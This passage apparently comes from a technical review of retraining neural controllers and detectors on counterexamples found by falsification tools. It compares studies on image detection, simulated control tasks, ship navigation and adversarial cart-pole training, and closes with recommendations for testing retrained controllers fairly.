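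In a separate experiment, the cycle of searching and retraining was repeated three times, with different numbers of counterexamples added each time. Precision and recall on ordinary images did not fall, and in the best third-round network they rose from 98 to over 99 per cent. But some of the earlier failures came back. On counterexamples from the first round, the original network's precision was 70 per cent and the best second-round network's was 86. Of the four third-round networks, one scored 84, but the other three scored between 71 and 75, losing most of the earlier gain. An engineer should therefore keep the counterexamples from every round and test each new version on all of them.

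Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021), tried to avoid such damage by repairing a finished policy only near its failures. Their method has four steps:

1. Bayesian optimisation chooses the conditions for 200 simulations, and the program collects the failed runs.
2. In each failed run, the program finds the first state in which the policy breaks the requirement.
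3. A helper policy starts from the states before that point and learns to avoid the violation.
4. The program shifts the original policy towards the helper's actions in those runs.

In a toy example, an agent walks along the bottom row of a small grid and crosses a forbidden square. The helper learns to move up a row at the start, so the repair has to change only the first action.

For the last step, let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the original policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi_c(a \mid s)$ the helper's probability. With $r = \pi(a \mid s) / \pi_c(a \mid s)$, the program adjusts the original policy to

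$$\text{maximise } \min\big(r,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\big),$$

where "clip" moves any value outside the range to its nearest end. Suppose the helper takes an action with probability 0.5, the original policy takes it with probability 0.1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The objective then rises until the original policy's probability reaches 0.6, after which there is nothing to gain from raising it further. But the formula includes only states from the corrected runs. Since a neural network uses the same weights in every state, the update can also change the policy's actions elsewhere.

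Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta tested the method on four standard simulated tasks and then searched again with the same program. The table gives the number of failures in 200 simulations.

| Policy | Cart-pole | Pendulum | Two-legged walker | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 174 | 80 | 41 | 41 |
| Trained from scratch with a penalty for violations | 179 | 89 | 45 | 42 |
| Trained from scratch on counterexamples only | 52 | 102 | 145 | 18 |
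| Trained from scratch on ordinary runs and counterexamples | 0 | 0 | 41 | 5 |
| Original, repaired near its failures | 0 | 89 | 0 | 0 |

Training on counterexamples alone more than tripled the walker's failures, and Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta attribute the new failures to the loss of ordinary skills. Mixing in ordinary runs prevented most of this damage. The repaired policies did best except on the pendulum, where the table lists 89 counterexamples. That number may have been copied by mistake from the row for the policy trained with a penalty, since according to the text no repaired policy had any counterexamples.

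The cart-pole experiment lacked an important control, a policy trained on random variations in the pole's length and mass and the strength of the push. The search varied all three, but the policy trained with a penalty had never experienced these variations. A policy trained on random variations might also have had few failures. In the TaxiNet study, the largest improvement came from broader training conditions of this kind.

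The evidence that the repairs left the rest of the policy intact is also limited. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta measured how much the repair shifted 1,000 sampled runs and considered the changes small. But they give no reward curve for the repaired policy, only for the original policy and the helper. The method also cannot handle temporal requirements, such as TaxiNet's 10-second deadline. In *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey extend the approach to policies for several agents that act together.

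The maritime study shows how much retraining on counterexamples can worsen performance in other situations. In each training round, its program generated 16 encounters with another ship. For each encounter, an optimiser tried up to 320 sequences of steering and speed commands for the other ship, to find one that made the trained ship break a rule about giving way. The program added the results to a pool of 1,024 encounters, and the ship trained on encounters from that pool. The control ships trained for the same 20 million steps on new random encounters.

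The researchers trained ten ships with each of three optimisers, plus ten control ships. The table gives average results, in per cent, on 10,000 random scenarios.

| Result | Random training | Falsification-driven training |
|---|---|---|
| Ship reached its goal | 75.1 | 44.3 to 46.7 |
| A give-way rule applied | 21.0 | 33.1 to 37.6 |
| Ship obeyed the rule when it applied | 78.3 | 89.2 to 90.0 |
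| Ship broke no rule, all scenarios | 95.7 | 96.3 to 96.6 |

The ships trained on counterexamples obeyed the rules in a larger share of their encounters but also got into more encounters, so the share of all scenarios with a violation fell only from 4.3 per cent to between 3.4 and 3.7 per cent. That difference is smaller than the typical variation among ships trained by the same method.

The ships trained on counterexamples also reached their goal far less often than the control ships, whose success rate was roughly 30 percentage points higher. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* describes a trade-off, in which a ship has to put the correct manoeuvre ahead of the direct route. But the control ships broke a rule in only 4.3 per cent of scenarios, so rule-breaking can account for at most 4.3 points of the difference. The ships trained on counterexamples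 had probably become too evasive, since they trained mainly on dangerous encounters. Some of the loss may also come from the training settings, which the researchers had tuned for the control ships. Mixing ordinary encounters into the training pool might recover some of the lost performance, but the study did not test this.

Engineers could instead leave the policy alone and add a safeguard that overrides it in dangerous states. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta considered using their helper policy this way but rejected the idea because forced overrides can reduce the reward and prevent the original policy from learning a better route. The maritime researchers recommend combining the trained policy with a safeguard because training alone does not guarantee that a ship will obey the rules. A safeguard can be proven safe only if engineers can build a provably safe fallback controller. An overly cautious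 safeguard would keep the ship from its goal.

### Searching again after retraining

A new search is a better test than replaying old failures, because it targets the retrained network. In the repeated cycles with SqueezeDet, every completed search found new failures, but the time needed to collect the counterexamples rose from about 6 hours in the first round to 14 in the second and 26 in the third. Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours. They regard the increasing search time as an informal measure of growing assurance.

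Because the search sampled images uniformly, the effort it took is a reasonable guide to the share of images that fail. If every round collected the same number of counterexamples, that share had fallen to less than an eighth of its original value by the fourth round. In a guided search, the same rise in effort would be weaker evidence that failures had become rarer, because retraining might only have changed the network so that low robustness no longer leads the search to the remaining failures.

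Shi and colleagues ran PSY-TaLiRo and their own tool, Synthify, on a larger network that balances a pendulum. PSY-TaLiRo found no violation in any of its 50 trials, while Synthify found one in every trial. An engineer who relied on PSY-TaLiRo would have had no counterexample to train on and would have stopped before the first round of retraining.

Repeating the cycle with one falsifier makes this problem worse. Suppose a controller fails in ten separate regions of the search space, and the falsifier can find eight of them. If retraining removes those eight, the falsifier's success rate drops to zero, but the controller still fails in the other two. Someone who sees only the success rate will conclude that the controller is safe.

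Training the controller and the falsifier together might avoid this, because the falsifier can adapt as the controller improves. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained two networks against each other. In their cart-pole task, the cart must follow a moving target while keeping the pole upright. An attacker network chooses the target's position and the friction, and a defender network pushes the cart. The attacker trains to lower the sum of the robustness values over short stretches of the run, and the defender to raise it.

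Bortolussi and colleagues trained the networks on two-second runs, then tested the defender against the trained attacker in 1,000 ten-second runs from random starting states. The defender met the requirements on both the pole's angle and the distance from the target in every run. Because the starting states were random, the defender probably fails from less than 0.3 per cent of all starting states, though this estimate applies only to this attacker.

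The attacker may not have been very strong. It was a small network with a single layer of ten neurons, and Bortolussi and colleagues tuned the amount of training so that the attacker would challenge the defender without preventing it from learning. That makes sense for training, but it makes the attacker a weak final test. A new search by CMA-ES, for example, might have found a sequence of target positions that the attacker never learned to produce. The defender's commands also switched rapidly back and forth, which the requirements allowed but could wear out real equipment. Bortolussi and colleagues compared the defender only with a conventional controller, so the study does not show whether a network trained on random targets and friction would have done as well.

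Wang and colleagues chose not to test their final controllers on falsified scenarios, because a controller is bound to receive a low reward in scenarios chosen to make it fail. That is a good reason not to compare average rewards, but they could still have counted how often S-TaLiRo found a collision. If it had found one within 20 simulations before the extra training and none in 2,000 simulations afterwards, that would have been useful evidence that the training helped.

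### Four meanings of "closed"

When researchers report that retraining has closed a gap, they may mean any of the following:

- **The known failures pass.** The controller meets its requirement on the counterexamples the engineer already has.
- **The same search finds nothing.** The original falsifier, with the same budget and search space, finds no new counterexample.
- **A different search finds nothing.** Another method also fails to find one in that space.
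- **Wider conditions cause no failures.** The controller also passes under conditions that the original search did not vary.

Even if a controller handles all its known failures, a new search may find others. A controller that passes two different searches may still fail when there is dirt on the camera lens. The table shows how researchers tested each system and which of these meanings of "closing the gaps" the result supports.

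| Study | Test after retraining | Control with equal extra ordinary data? | Meaning supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeDet, Dreossi and colleagues | Held-out failures of the old network, then new random searches | No, only altered copies of old images | None, since each completed search found more failures |
| TaxiNet, Fremont and colleagues | Random runs from the original Scenic program | Yes | None, since at least 14 per cent of runs still failed |
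| Four simulated tasks, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta | New search by the same falsifier | No | The same search finds nothing, for three tasks and perhaps the pendulum |
| Braking assistant, Wang and colleagues | Recorded and random traffic | Yes, recorded traffic | None, since a few collisions remained |
| Cruise control, Wang and colleagues | Recorded and random traffic | Yes, recorded traffic | A different search finds nothing, if random sampling counts as one |
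| Cart-pole, Bortolussi and colleagues | The trained attacker, from new starting states | No | The same search finds nothing, in a weak sense, because the attacker did not train further |
| Ships, *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* | Random encounters, and encounters from the training pools | Yes, equal training steps | None, since the ships still broke about a tenth of the rules that applied |

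The second test in the maritime study used 10,000 encounters from the training pools of all 30 falsification-driven ships, drawn from different stages of training. Only about one encounter in 30 came from any given ship's own pool, so most were new to it rather than replays of its old failures. When a rule applied, the falsification-driven ships obeyed it in about 72 per cent of these encounters and the control ships in 36 per cent. But the optimisers had generated the encounters to make earlier versions of the ships break the rules, so a new search against the final versions would probably have found more violations.

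The falsification-driven ships also had the advantage of extra computation that isn't counted in training steps. The search could run up to 320 simulations for each of 16 encounters, or 5,120 per training round. The control ships received no extra training to compensate.

None of these studies tested whether a controller still passed under conditions that the search had left out. Wang and colleagues came closest by testing on random traffic, which was not in the recorded traffic used for ordinary training. But the random traffic varied only the lead car's starting position, speed and acceleration, as S-TaLiRo had. An icy road or a faulty distance sensor would have been a harder test.

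### How to test a retrained controller

For a fair test, the engineer should set aside some counterexamples and a sample of ordinary conditions before retraining, and train at least two networks for comparison. The first trains again on the old data from new random weights, which shows how many counterexamples disappear by chance. The second trains on as many new ordinary examples as the main network receives counterexamples. If the second does as well as the main network, the engineer needed more data but not a falsifier to choose it. Each version should be trained several times, because training is partly random.

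After retraining, the original falsifier should search again with new random seeds and at least the original budget. The report should state how many searches succeeded and how many simulations they took. A different kind of falsifier should then search the same space. For the pendulum network that Shi and colleagues tested, the second falsifier would have exposed the failures.

The engineer also needs random runs, with the same conditions for the old and new controllers. Suppose the old controller fails in 50 of 5,000 random runs and the new one in 25. A run-by-run comparison might show that retraining fixed 40 failures and caused 15 new ones. The 15 would not be visible from the totals alone, and they may be more serious than the failures they replaced. For the same reason, the engineer should measure whether the controller still does its job, such as reaching the goal, and how often each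 rule applied.

Testing wider conditions means leaving at least one condition out of both the search and the training, such as a second runway or a dirty lens for a taxiing plane. If the engineer then trains on the failures this test reveals, the next version must be tested on a different held-out condition.
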